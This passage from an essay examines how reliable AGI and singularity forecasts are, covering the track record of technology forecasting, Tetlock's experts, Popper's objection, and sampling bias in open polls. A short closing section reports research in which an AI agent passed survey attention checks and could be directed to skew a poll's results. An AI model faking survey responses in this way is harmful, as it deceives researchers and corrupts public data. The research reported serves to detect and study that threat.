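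The formulas were more accurate than the experts. The actual cost fell within the formulas' ranges much more often, and their middle estimates were closer. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues thought that government policy and market changes had probably sped up progress. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article on the study from the climate research centre CMCC, the team cautioned that the study covered one period and a set of technologies whose costs tend to move together. Six technologies that benefited from the same policies are closer to one independent test of the forecasts than to six.

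Forecasts about energy technology have been wrong in both directions. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many forecasts are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture. Solar panels and batteries are mass-produced, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines had no comparable history of production.

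Experts seem to do better when researchers ask them about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of predicting costs. A formula based on past technologies then turns the ratings into a rate of cost decline. When researchers tested this method on two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, its predicted ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

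A similar division of work might help with AI. Researchers know which tasks current systems fail at and how much they use AI in their own work, but few have experience predicting when a singularity will happen. The AI Futures Project's uplift formula already works roughly this way. The dates it gave still varied by about two and a half years depending on who measured uplift, so the method helps only if the observations are good.

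| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted 33 years ahead | A panel rated the prediction good and fulfilled | About 45%, but 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, mostly 20 years ahead or less | Event within 30% of the horizon from the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
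| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–29 years ahead | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |
| Meng and colleagues | Costs of six energy technologies in 2019 | Actual cost within the range and near the middle estimate | Formulas beat experts |

The success rates in the table range from 14% to 80%, partly because the studies addressed different questions. A survey that gives a year for AGI is most like the forecasts in the second row, which had the lowest success rate.

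### Why the record is hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a record of forecasts at least ten years ahead that he could learn from, and mostly failed to find one. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, one from 1964 predicted that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might include a chess computer or a program that does well only on IQ tests.

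Some precise forecasts are nearly as hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. It is unclear what counts as a city, and the sources researchers used had figures for other years but not for 2000. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

A study's reported success rate usually doesn't show readers how hard the questions were. A prediction that there would still be cars in 2000, for example, would have been right but required little skill. To measure skill, researchers would need to know how well an ordinary educated person or a simple trend line would have done on the same questions, and few old studies recorded that. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with a random model, but Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. Meng and colleagues avoid this problem because their formulas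 provide the comparison.

Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their answers. Because the studies were not experiments, they can't show why some forecasters did better. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate, but perhaps people use quantitative methods mainly for technologies that are already predictable.

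People who argue about long-range forecasting often avoid these difficulties by picking examples. Muehlhauser noticed that believers list old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list famous failures. Believers often cite Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had scored them. The surviving examples are also skewed, because readers fifty years later are more likely to come across a startling hit or an absurd miss than a dull forecast that was roughly right.

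The 14% and the 76% both have wide margins of error, and neither applies directly to AGI, but this doesn't mean that long-range forecasting is impossible.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by collecting forecasts himself. From the 1980s, he asked specialists for probabilities on precise political and economic questions, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Exactly one answer had to be right, so he knew how often a random guesser would succeed (one time in three in that example). He reported the main results in a 2005 book, which people often summarise by saying that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

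Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say that summary is wrong in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy or economic growth. But the book did not show that they were no better than chance. It also contained almost nothing about forecasts beyond five years, because few of those had come due. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further ahead, though Muehlhauser thought the decline was smaller than he had expected from how people talked about it.

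The longer forecasts came due in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He and his co-authors chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, since borders and nuclear status change slowly, with changes in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

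The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later article by Tetlock and others, calls the nuclear result a surprise. That result is perhaps the best evidence that expertise can help at long range. But the study was small, gave the experts little time to think, and counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. When the researchers recalculated the scores for alternative histories, the specialists' advantage grew if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

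The nuclear specialists were good at judging which countries were more likely to develop nuclear weapons. They could compare Pakistan with Ireland, and they knew what a weapons programme needs because several countries had already built one. AGI surveys are about a single event that has never happened, so respondents have no cases to compare. A closer equivalent would be to ask AI researchers which professions AI will automate first. Their ranking might be good even if their dates were wrong.

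Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with. This suggests a rough test for AI experts. If they do no better than others on short-range questions, there is little reason to expect them to do better on long-range ones. The experts in the 2022 tournament barely pass this test, because their lead over the superforecasters on AI probably comes from a single surprise.

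Some errors at long range come from arithmetic and not from ignorance. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance each year compounds to about 63% over a century. Some people add the percentages and get 100%, while others average them and say 1%. Tetlock and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people underestimated how fast such risks accumulate. A researcher who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next decade, and the same chance in each later decade if it hasn't yet arrived, should give it a 41% chance within fifty years. If many researchers underestimate this and say 20%, that might explain part of why AI Impacts gets later dates when it specifies the years and asks for probabilities, although nobody has tested this.

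### When to trust an expert's judgement

The best-known account of when experts will do well comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. Kahneman studied the errors of confident professionals, and Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions in seconds. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that experts need surroundings regular enough for what they see to be a reliable guide to what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

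James Shanteau, another psychologist, had made a similar argument in 1992 by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers tend to perform poorly. He attributed the difference more to the task than to the person. Experts do better when similar problems recur, when they learn how their decisions turned out, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they judge things rather than human behaviour.

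| Condition | Tomorrow's rain | Next year's AI test scores | The year of a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surroundings are regular | Mostly | Partly, since scores often follow trends | Unknown, and most definitions imply a break |
| The problem keeps coming back | Daily | With each new model | Never so far |
| Feedback is quick | Next day | Within about a year | Possibly after decades |
| Feedback is clear | Yes | Usually | No agreed test exists |
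| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Partly | Only if people know which parts matter |
| It concerns things, not people | Yes | Mostly | No, since investment and regulation matter |

A singularity date doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. AI researchers can still develop excellent judgement about which changes to a model's training will work, because they often see the results within days. But they have never had feedback on predictions of a singularity, so it is a mistake to assume that their judgement extends to predicting one.

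Experts may also have a professional reason to think their subject important. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to overestimate the danger of proliferation for this reason, though they also thought sensible specialists would avoid raising too many false alarms. Feedback normally limits this tendency. A weather forecaster who predicts rain every day soon learns of the mistake, but an expert can keep predicting a singularity in twenty years for an entire career because the feedback comes so slowly.

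AI Impacts took a milder view of the same evidence. It observed that experts forecast very well in some fields, such as astronomy and chemistry, so we can infer little about any one field from experts' general reputation for poor forecasting. AI seemed to share several features of the fields where experts do badly, but AI Impacts had not investigated how badly, and it still thought that AI researchers' combined forecasts could be fairly informative. That seems right for questions such as whether HLMI is more likely than not this century. Given the conditions under which expertise helps, there is much less reason to rely on the difference between a forecast of 2042 and one of 2060.

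### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The commenter's deeper objection is philosophical, and better data would not answer it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can tell us today what we will only know tomorrow. The physicist David Deutsch applies the same reasoning to science, arguing that anyone who could predict the content of a future theory would already have the theory. The commenter added that nobody yet has a correct theory of intelligence, so nobody can know how hard it will be to build one.

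The first step of this argument is hard to fault. But it concerns the content of a discovery, and a forecaster may only need its date or the general rate of progress. Suppose that the price of computation falls by 30% a year, and that some project will become affordable when the price has fallen a hundredfold. The wait will be

log(100) ÷ −log(0.7) ≈ 13 years

If the true rate is 25% or 35%, the wait becomes 16 or 11 years. The forecaster doesn't need to know which inventions will make chips cheaper. Meng and colleagues' formulas included nothing about how engineers would improve solar panels, yet they predicted better than people who knew a great deal about it. Popper himself accepted that economists could predict what would follow under given conditions.

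A follower of Popper can answer that a trend is also made up of discoveries, and that nothing guarantees the next one. Kay's examples support this, since progress in transport and materials slowed after the 1960s. Trends seem most reliable when they rest on many small improvements, because no single failure matters much. They are less reliable for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that several reasonable versions of Wright's law give quite different future costs, even with the same learning rate.

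Some AI trends are of the safer kind. Sarma and colleagues think that growth in computing power, growth in investment and the regular improvement of models with scale are all informative about the near future. A forecast of how much computing power AI companies will use in 2028 therefore has a fairly solid basis. To turn it into a date for AGI, the forecaster also has to know how much computing power AGI needs and whether it needs anything else.

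The argument can also fail in the other direction, because experts may know what will be discovered without knowing when. AI Impacts cites the Higgs boson as a successful expert prediction. Physicists proposed the particle in 1964 and knew roughly what they were looking for, but did not find it until 2012.

The reply to Popper breaks down when an unknown number of discoveries is still missing. Imagine that AGI needs several new ideas, one after another, and that each takes eight years on average, with the same chance of arriving in any year. Even someone who knew that rate exactly would get very different dates depending on the number of ideas:

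| Discoveries still missing | Years until a 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 20 | 157 |

A forecaster who thinks these three numbers are equally likely would have a median of about 38 years, but would also have to give a 10% chance that AGI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 177. Most surveys would publish only the median, which is a legitimate answer to a survey question but gives almost no information about when to expect AGI.

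AI researchers disagree about what is missing. The commenter named four of them, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins, and observed that each is confident in his plan for reaching AGI, but the plans have little in common. Other researchers think that nothing fundamental is missing and that bigger versions of current systems will be enough. If they are right, extending the trends is a reasonable way to estimate a date, and Popper's argument is weak. Progress since 2022 is some evidence for their view, because systems built largely on existing methods have passed tests that most forecasters thought were years away. But a system can pass many tests and still lack ideas that are needed for other kinds of work.

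AI could also shorten the wait for each discovery by doing part of the research, and the eight-year average would then no longer hold. A forecaster would be uncertain about both how many ideas are missing and how fast they will arrive. Sceptics could best help reduce the first uncertainty by naming an ability they think current methods cannot reach without a new idea, before anyone tries. If systems acquire it without one, fewer discoveries were probably missing than the sceptics thought.

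## Who answers an open online poll

The commenter with the random number generator was replying to a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Other users chose years, and their median date for a singularity was 2038.5. The two middle votes fell on neighbouring options, 2037 and 2040, and the organiser took the midpoint, so the half-year is not a sign of precision. Whether we can infer anything about a wider group from this date depends on how the voters came to take part, which the organisers of such polls often don't know.

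### Who took part in five polls

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked people online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, he got 888 replies from unspecified "friends", and about half of them named a date before 2050. AI Impacts took these results second-hand from *How long until human-level AI?* by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011). A table in AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* lists the respondents' field as "Futurism?" and gives no response rate.

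A year earlier, participants had given far later dates at AI@50, a conference Dartmouth College held on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop that launched the field. They voted in the room with wireless devices rather than online, but they too could choose whether to answer. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) later obtained them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of 123 votes on when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 were for more than fifty years, 50 were for never, and 23 (19%) were for a date within fifty years.

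The two polls asked different questions of different people, and nothing that happened in AI between them explains such different answers. The Dartmouth audience included all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, other prominent researchers, a group of graduate students and a few theoreticians. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* includes Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, includes the host's guess that many respondents to both polls were not AI experts.

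Journalists described the voters in a 2018 poll as experts. That August, more than 500 people attended a conference on human-level AI in Prague, according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*. GoodAI, the local host, ran the poll with SingularityNET, and both companies were trying to build general AI. A World Economic Forum article (2018) reported that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, 28% thought it would take twenty, and 2% said it would never exist. The published accounts don't give the number of votes. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) called the poll a "practice survey" for a worldwide study of public opinion.

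The conference combined three others, including the main conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People from the AGI conference also gave earlier dates than the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET's chief executive, nevertheless took the poll as a sign that more and more experts expected an early singularity. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) quotes him adding that this is what his company is working toward. A single poll can't show that a view is spreading, and this one mostly reached people who already took the prospect seriously.

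*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the forum poll, asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now, and when the singularity would occur. The medians were 2035 and 2038.5. The poll opened no later than 23 December 2025, because someone had linked to it by then. The results don't include the number of voters. The singularity question must have had an even number of votes, because its median falls between two options, which can't happen with an odd number. A companion poll by the same organiser, on whether to slow AI down, drew 39 votes, so this one was probably small too.

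Cybernews ran the most recent of the five, surveying 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI, so the 22.3% doesn't contradict AI Impacts' date of 2042.

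Everyone in the Cybernews survey had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, but a single preprint was enough to qualify. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews found the 103 respondents. Cybernews could have written to a random sample of authors or posted a link on social media, and the first method would make the result much more trustworthy.

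| Poll | Who could answer | Votes | Main result | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference participants | 123 | 19% within 50 years | 41% |
| Klein, 2007 | "Friends" | 888 | About half before 2050 | Unknown |
| Prague, 2018 | Conference attendees | Unknown | 37% within 10 years, another 28% within 20 | 2% |
| Effective Altruism Forum, by December 2025 | Forum users | Unknown | Medians of 2035 (AGI) and 2038.5 (singularity) | Unknown |
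| Cybernews, October 2026 | Authors of AI papers or preprints | 103 | 22% say AGI exists, another 44% within 5 years | 4% |

### What chance does to a small poll

Even a fair poll would be imprecise at some of these sizes. If someone drew 20 forum users at random and all of them answered, each answer would have an even chance of falling before the true median of all the forum's users. With the answers arranged from earliest to latest, the true median could be earlier than the 6th only if five or fewer answers fell before it. The chance of that is about 2%, the same as getting five or fewer heads in 20 coin tosses. The same calculation applies at the other end, so the interval from the 6th answer to the 15th would contain the true median about 96% of the time. Any narrower interval that leaves out the same number of answers at each end would fall short of the usual 95%.

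Suppose the 20 votes are 2027, 2029, 2030, three for 2032, five for 2035, 2037, two for 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080, 2150 and never. The median is 2035, but the interval runs from 2032 to 2045. It extends further above the median because the later answers are more spread out, which is typical of polls about AGI. A second poll of 20 different users could easily produce a median five years later even if nobody had changed their mind.

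For a percentage *p* from *n* random answers, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a result of 22.3% among 103 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 14% to 30%. For a result of 50% among Klein's 888 respondents, the margin is only about 3 points. An organiser needs four times as many answers to halve the margin.

These margins account only for random sampling error. Klein's and the forum's respondents were not chosen at random, and there is no evidence that Cybernews's were. Klein's poll has the smallest margin of the five, but its respondents are the hardest to identify.

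### When answering depends on opinion

In a hypothetical forum of 10,000 users, half expect AGI by 2050 and half expect it later. Those who expect it sooner find the subject more interesting, so 1.5% of them answer a poll about it, compared with 0.5% of the others. The poll gets 75 votes from the first group and 25 from the second, so it shows 75% expecting AGI by 2050, when the true figure is 50%.

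The median also shifts. Suppose a third of all users expect AGI by 2035. If 1.5% of them vote, they supply 50 of the 100 votes, so the published median will be 2035. The median of all 10,000 users is 2050, so the poll is off by 15 years even though everyone voted honestly and only once.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, showed that the error in any sample's average is exactly

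*ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ *n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the number of people in the population and *n* is the number who answered. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much opinions vary across the population. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly people's opinions are related to whether they answered, with everyone in the population coded as 1 if they answered and 0 if they didn't. If *ρ* is zero, the sample's average equals the population's. A random draw keeps *ρ* close to zero, usually within about 0.02 in a population of 10,000, because selection doesn't depend on people's opinions.

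In the imaginary forum, *ρ* is only about 0.05, but it is multiplied by √(9,900 ÷ 100), which is nearly 10, so the error is about half a standard deviation. When opinion divides evenly between yes and no, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and half of that is the 25-point error above.

A random sample of *m* answers typically misses by *σ* ÷ √*m*. For this to equal half a standard deviation, *m* has to be 4. The forum's 100 votes are therefore about as informative as 4 random ones. More votes help much less than one might expect if the correlation stays the same:

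| Replies from 10,000 people | Error when *ρ* = 0.05 | Equivalent number of random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 standard deviations | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 400 |

Even if half of the forum's users replied, the poll would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400 users who all answered.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real open poll, because nobody knows *ρ* and the population is often unclear. The forum poll might represent everyone who saw it, everyone with an account, or all effective altruists. Its organiser suspected that effective altruists who work on AI were more likely than others to vote, and that they expected AGI sooner. If so, the published medians would be too early for effective altruists in general and too late for people who work on AI safety. The organiser had not recorded voters' occupations, so nobody could check.

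People can also skip the poll because they object to the question. Someone who thinks the date is unknowable, like the commenter with the random number generator, has an obvious reason not to vote, so the median reflects only people who were willing to name a year. Others may vote without much thought. In *Three polls*, Tremlett (2025) hosted an earlier timelines poll on the same forum and told users that it was "no crime to vote based on vibes". He presented the poll as a check on the community's mood and said the voting slider was not an ideal way to record a forecast.

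Doubters may also have stayed out of the field, as some do in AI research. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* observed that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so a survey at a meeting of those leaders would miss most people with that view even if everyone there responded.

### The same arithmetic for an expert survey

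Invited surveys can have the same error. AI Impacts' 2024 wave received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, as Portfolio reported. If the correlation between replying and opinion were 0.05 there too, the error would be about 0.15 standard deviations, and the survey would be about as accurate as a random sample of 46. On a question that divided researchers evenly, about 12% of one side and 9% of the other would reply, so the survey would show 57% on one side.

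The 0.05 is an illustration, and there are reasons to think the real figure is lower. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 and found similar response rates across most groups. Besides the gap for people educated in Asia, the main exception was women, who replied at about 66% of the overall rate. If women were a tenth of the people invited, as AI Impacts' figures suggest, the correlation between being a woman and replying was about −0.05, so a trait can affect who replies by about as much as the illustration assumes.

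But a gender gap in replies distorts the average date only to the extent that men and women predict different dates. If gender had a correlation of 0.1 with the predicted date, and the date was related to replying only through gender, the correlation between replying and the date would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, where 0.05 is the correlation between gender and replying. Chance often produces a correlation at least that large in a random draw from 20,000 people. The correlation would reach 0.05 only if the predicted date itself, or something closely tied to it, influenced whether people replied about as much as gender did.

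AI Impacts can't rule out that people's views on AI influenced whether they answered its survey, because it can look up where non-respondents studied but not what they think. Its vague invitation makes such an influence less likely. Someone who sees "AI timelines" at the top of a forum post knows the poll's topic before deciding whether to take part, so the correlation between views and participation is probably considerably higher in a forum poll.

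### Why size doesn't cure bias

Polls about AGI can't be checked against a true answer yet, but surveys about COVID-19 vaccination can. In early 2021 several organisations asked Americans whether they had received a vaccine, while health authorities were counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count. Facebook and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest, which collected about 250,000 replies a week. The Census Bureau's survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000.

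By May 2021, the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's by 14. The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of addresses and provided internet access to people who lacked it. About half of the panel members it contacted replied, compared with only about 1% of the people Facebook invited.

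A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so anyone relying on the usual formula would have been very confident in a badly wrong figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that at its worst the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10. By Meng's identity, a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error in a population of about 255 million adults. The Census Bureau had adjusted its results for age, sex, education and race, so its respondents must have differed from other Americans in ways those categories didn't capture.

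Adjustment can work, though, if the organiser has the right information. *Forecasting Elections with Non-representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes a poll run on the Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. About 346,000 people took part over 45 days. Men made up 93% of them, compared with 47% of voters in the exit poll, and people under 30 made up 65%, compared with 19%. The raw answers pointed to a large win for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

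The researchers had asked everyone for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. They used the answers to divide the electorate into 176,256 types of voter. Most types had few respondents or none, so they used a statistical model to estimate each type's opinion partly from similar types. They weighted each type by its share of voters in the 2008 exit poll. The corrected figures were close to those of the leading poll analysts and to Barack Obama's actual share of the vote.

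Suppose that 80% of the voters in a forum poll work on AI, and that 70% of them expect AGI by 2035, compared with 30% of the other voters. The raw result is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If only 20% of the forum's users work on AI, weighting each group by its share of users gives a corrected figure of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

To make this correction, the organiser would have to ask respondents their occupation and know what share of all users work in each one. The correction would still fail if, among people who work on AI, those who expect AGI early were more likely to answer the poll. The Xbox team could largely avoid that problem because party and past vote predict the next vote so well. Nobody has found comparable facts that predict when a person expects AGI, and no exit poll exists to supply the weights for a group like Klein's "friends".

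### How the options shape the date

Even with the right respondents, the available answers affect the result. The forum poll's slider had 21 options, with 2050 in the middle. They were one year apart until 2030, then increasingly far apart until 2300, followed by "later" and "never". Users who had no firm view and stayed near the middle would have voted for a year around 2050, and a scale centred on 2100 might have drawn later votes from the same people. Nobody tested this, but AI Impacts' respondents gave different dates depending on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities.

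The slider didn't show the years either, so users had to look them up in a list. The forum's software displayed one user's vote for 2029 as "70% 2026", and another commenter had to work out what it meant. Some voters may have picked years they didn't intend. The organiser estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 instead of 2035 if users could have chosen any date.

The median date for the singularity is three and a half years after the median for AGI, but this may not be the gap that forum users expect. Comparing medians was misleading for the organiser's third question, which asked when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or political unrest. The medians put this about one year after AGI, but when the organiser matched each person's answers, the gap was about three years. Users also had several definitions of the singularity to choose from.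 One who voted for 2040 took it to mean that physical resources would double every year or faster, while others may have voted on when prediction would fail.

Future Timeline's headline about the Prague poll announced human-level AI "within five to ten years", based on the largest group of respondents, which was only 37% of the total. Adding the 28% who chose twenty years brings the share to 65%, so the median respondent was in that second group. The size of each group also depends on how the organiser divides the answers. If the ten-year option had been split in two, twenty years might have been the most common answer, and the same opinions could have produced a headline date a decade later.

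The median answer in the Cybernews survey was three to five years, as 46.6% of respondents chose an earlier option. In total, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both. Those two answers are compatible, but these respondents were estimating the date of a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

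Leaving out "never" can change a date by decades. Another question at AI@50 was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine:

| Answer | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 5 |
| Within 10 years | 11 | 16 |
| Within 25 years | 9 | 25 |
| Within 50 years | 19 | 44 |
| Within 100 years or more | 26 | 70 |
| Never | 19 | 89 |

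The median of the 89 votes is the 45th, which falls in the row for 100 years or more. If the poll had not offered "never" and the 19 people who chose it had not voted, the median of the remaining 70 votes would have fallen in the row for 50 years. If those 19 had chosen the latest available date instead, the median would not have changed. When a poll has no "never" option, a reader who sees only the median date can't tell whether such people skipped the poll or chose the latest date.

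The wording of the question also affects the answers. On the same day at Dartmouth, "never" received 41% of votes on the question about every aspect of intelligence, 21% on this one, and 14% on one about understanding the brain's architecture. The three questions drew 123, 89, and 110 votes respectively, so some people evidently skipped questions. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) told participants at another conference that they could answer "never", and only two of the 35 replies implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible.

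Organisers can also offer "never" as an answer and then leave it out of the summary. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 7 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the year when high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, and 28 did so for the year when it would be 90% likely. The averages exclude these answers. If the medians do too, the effect on the 50% date is small, but the published 90% date of 2075 is too early. With the 28 included, the median would be the year by which about 60% of the other respondents, rather than 50%, had placed their 90% date.

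## What anonymity hides and what it protects

People use "anonymous" for three different arrangements. In an open poll, anyone with the link can answer and nobody knows who did. In a survey of a known list, the organiser chooses whom to invite but doesn't connect the answers to names. On a forecasting website, someone can use the same made-up name for years while the site scores their forecasts.

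| Arrangement | Can readers check expertise? | One vote per person? | Past accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open poll | No | No | No |
| Survey of a known list | Yes, for the list as a whole | Usually, if each invitation works only once | No |
| Lasting pseudonym with scores | Only through the record | Only one per account | Yes, on questions that have resolved |

Some polls fall between these types. The Effective Altruism Forum poll was open to any user, but the organiser could link each person's answers across questions, so it wasn't fully anonymous.

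When forecasts are scored under a pseudonym, readers can't tell whether the forecaster is a professor or a student, but this matters little if they can see how a few hundred of the forecasts turned out. Short records are less trustworthy because one person may own many accounts. Suppose someone opens a hundred accounts and answers ten yes-or-no questions on each by tossing a coin. Each account has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 66%. The owner can then show off that account and abandon the rest.

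### Careless, joking and repeated answers

In February 2022, researchers asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, a licence held by approximately 0% of Americans. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 12% of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of respondents who claimed to be Hispanic.

False answers like these can produce alarming headlines. An opt-in poll in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew asked an identically worded question of a panel it had recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, and 3% of the under-30s agreed. Pew blamed the difference on "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect a reward and may lie about their age or ethnicity to qualify.

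*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with four trap questions. One asked whether they had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said yes. Another asked about a social network that Pew had made up, and 6% claimed to use it. Altogether, 18% fell for at least one trap.

How much this would distort a poll about AI depends on which options careless people choose. Suppose that 40% of sincere voters expect AGI within 10 years, 30% in 10 to 20 years, 20% in 20 to 50 years and 10% later, while none choose "never". If 18% of all votes are careless and spread evenly over the five options, "never" will get 3.6% of the vote, but the median will stay in the 10-to-20-year group. But inattentive people tend to pick options near the top of a list, as Mercer notes. If all the careless voters tick the first option, its share will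 rise to 51%, and a majority will appear to expect AGI within a decade.

Pew's figures come from general surveys, and most of the people it blames answer for money. They have no reason to take an unpaid poll about the singularity, but such a poll may still attract people who answer for fun, the "trolls" in the title of Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). The forum commenter who drew years from a random number generator said so, but in an anonymous poll a vote chosen that way would look like any other.

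Repeat voting is harder to measure. Mercer's closest figure is for duplicate internet addresses, which appeared in 10% of the 5,369 cases that failed an automated screening, or about 5% of the whole sample. Some of these may have been different people sharing a connection, and some repeat voters may have used several. Registered accounts don't always belong to the people who opened them, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts by people buying and selling worker identities for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

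One person voting repeatedly can greatly distort a small poll. In the earlier example of 20 votes with a median of 2035, nine extra votes for 2027 would move the median to 2032, and nine extra votes for "never" would move it to 2045. Nine votes would hardly affect a poll the size of Klein's, which had 888 replies, but with an open link one person could cast many more.

### Answers from language models

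Software can now fill in surveys convincingly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent on 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and distracted people. The agent passed 99.8% of them, failing about 12. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such an agent to push a poll towards a chosen result.

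Whether many people are doing this is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey is much easier than joining a managed panel and staying in it unnoticed. The better panels keep a lasting identity for each member and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. The distinction is sound, although one of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

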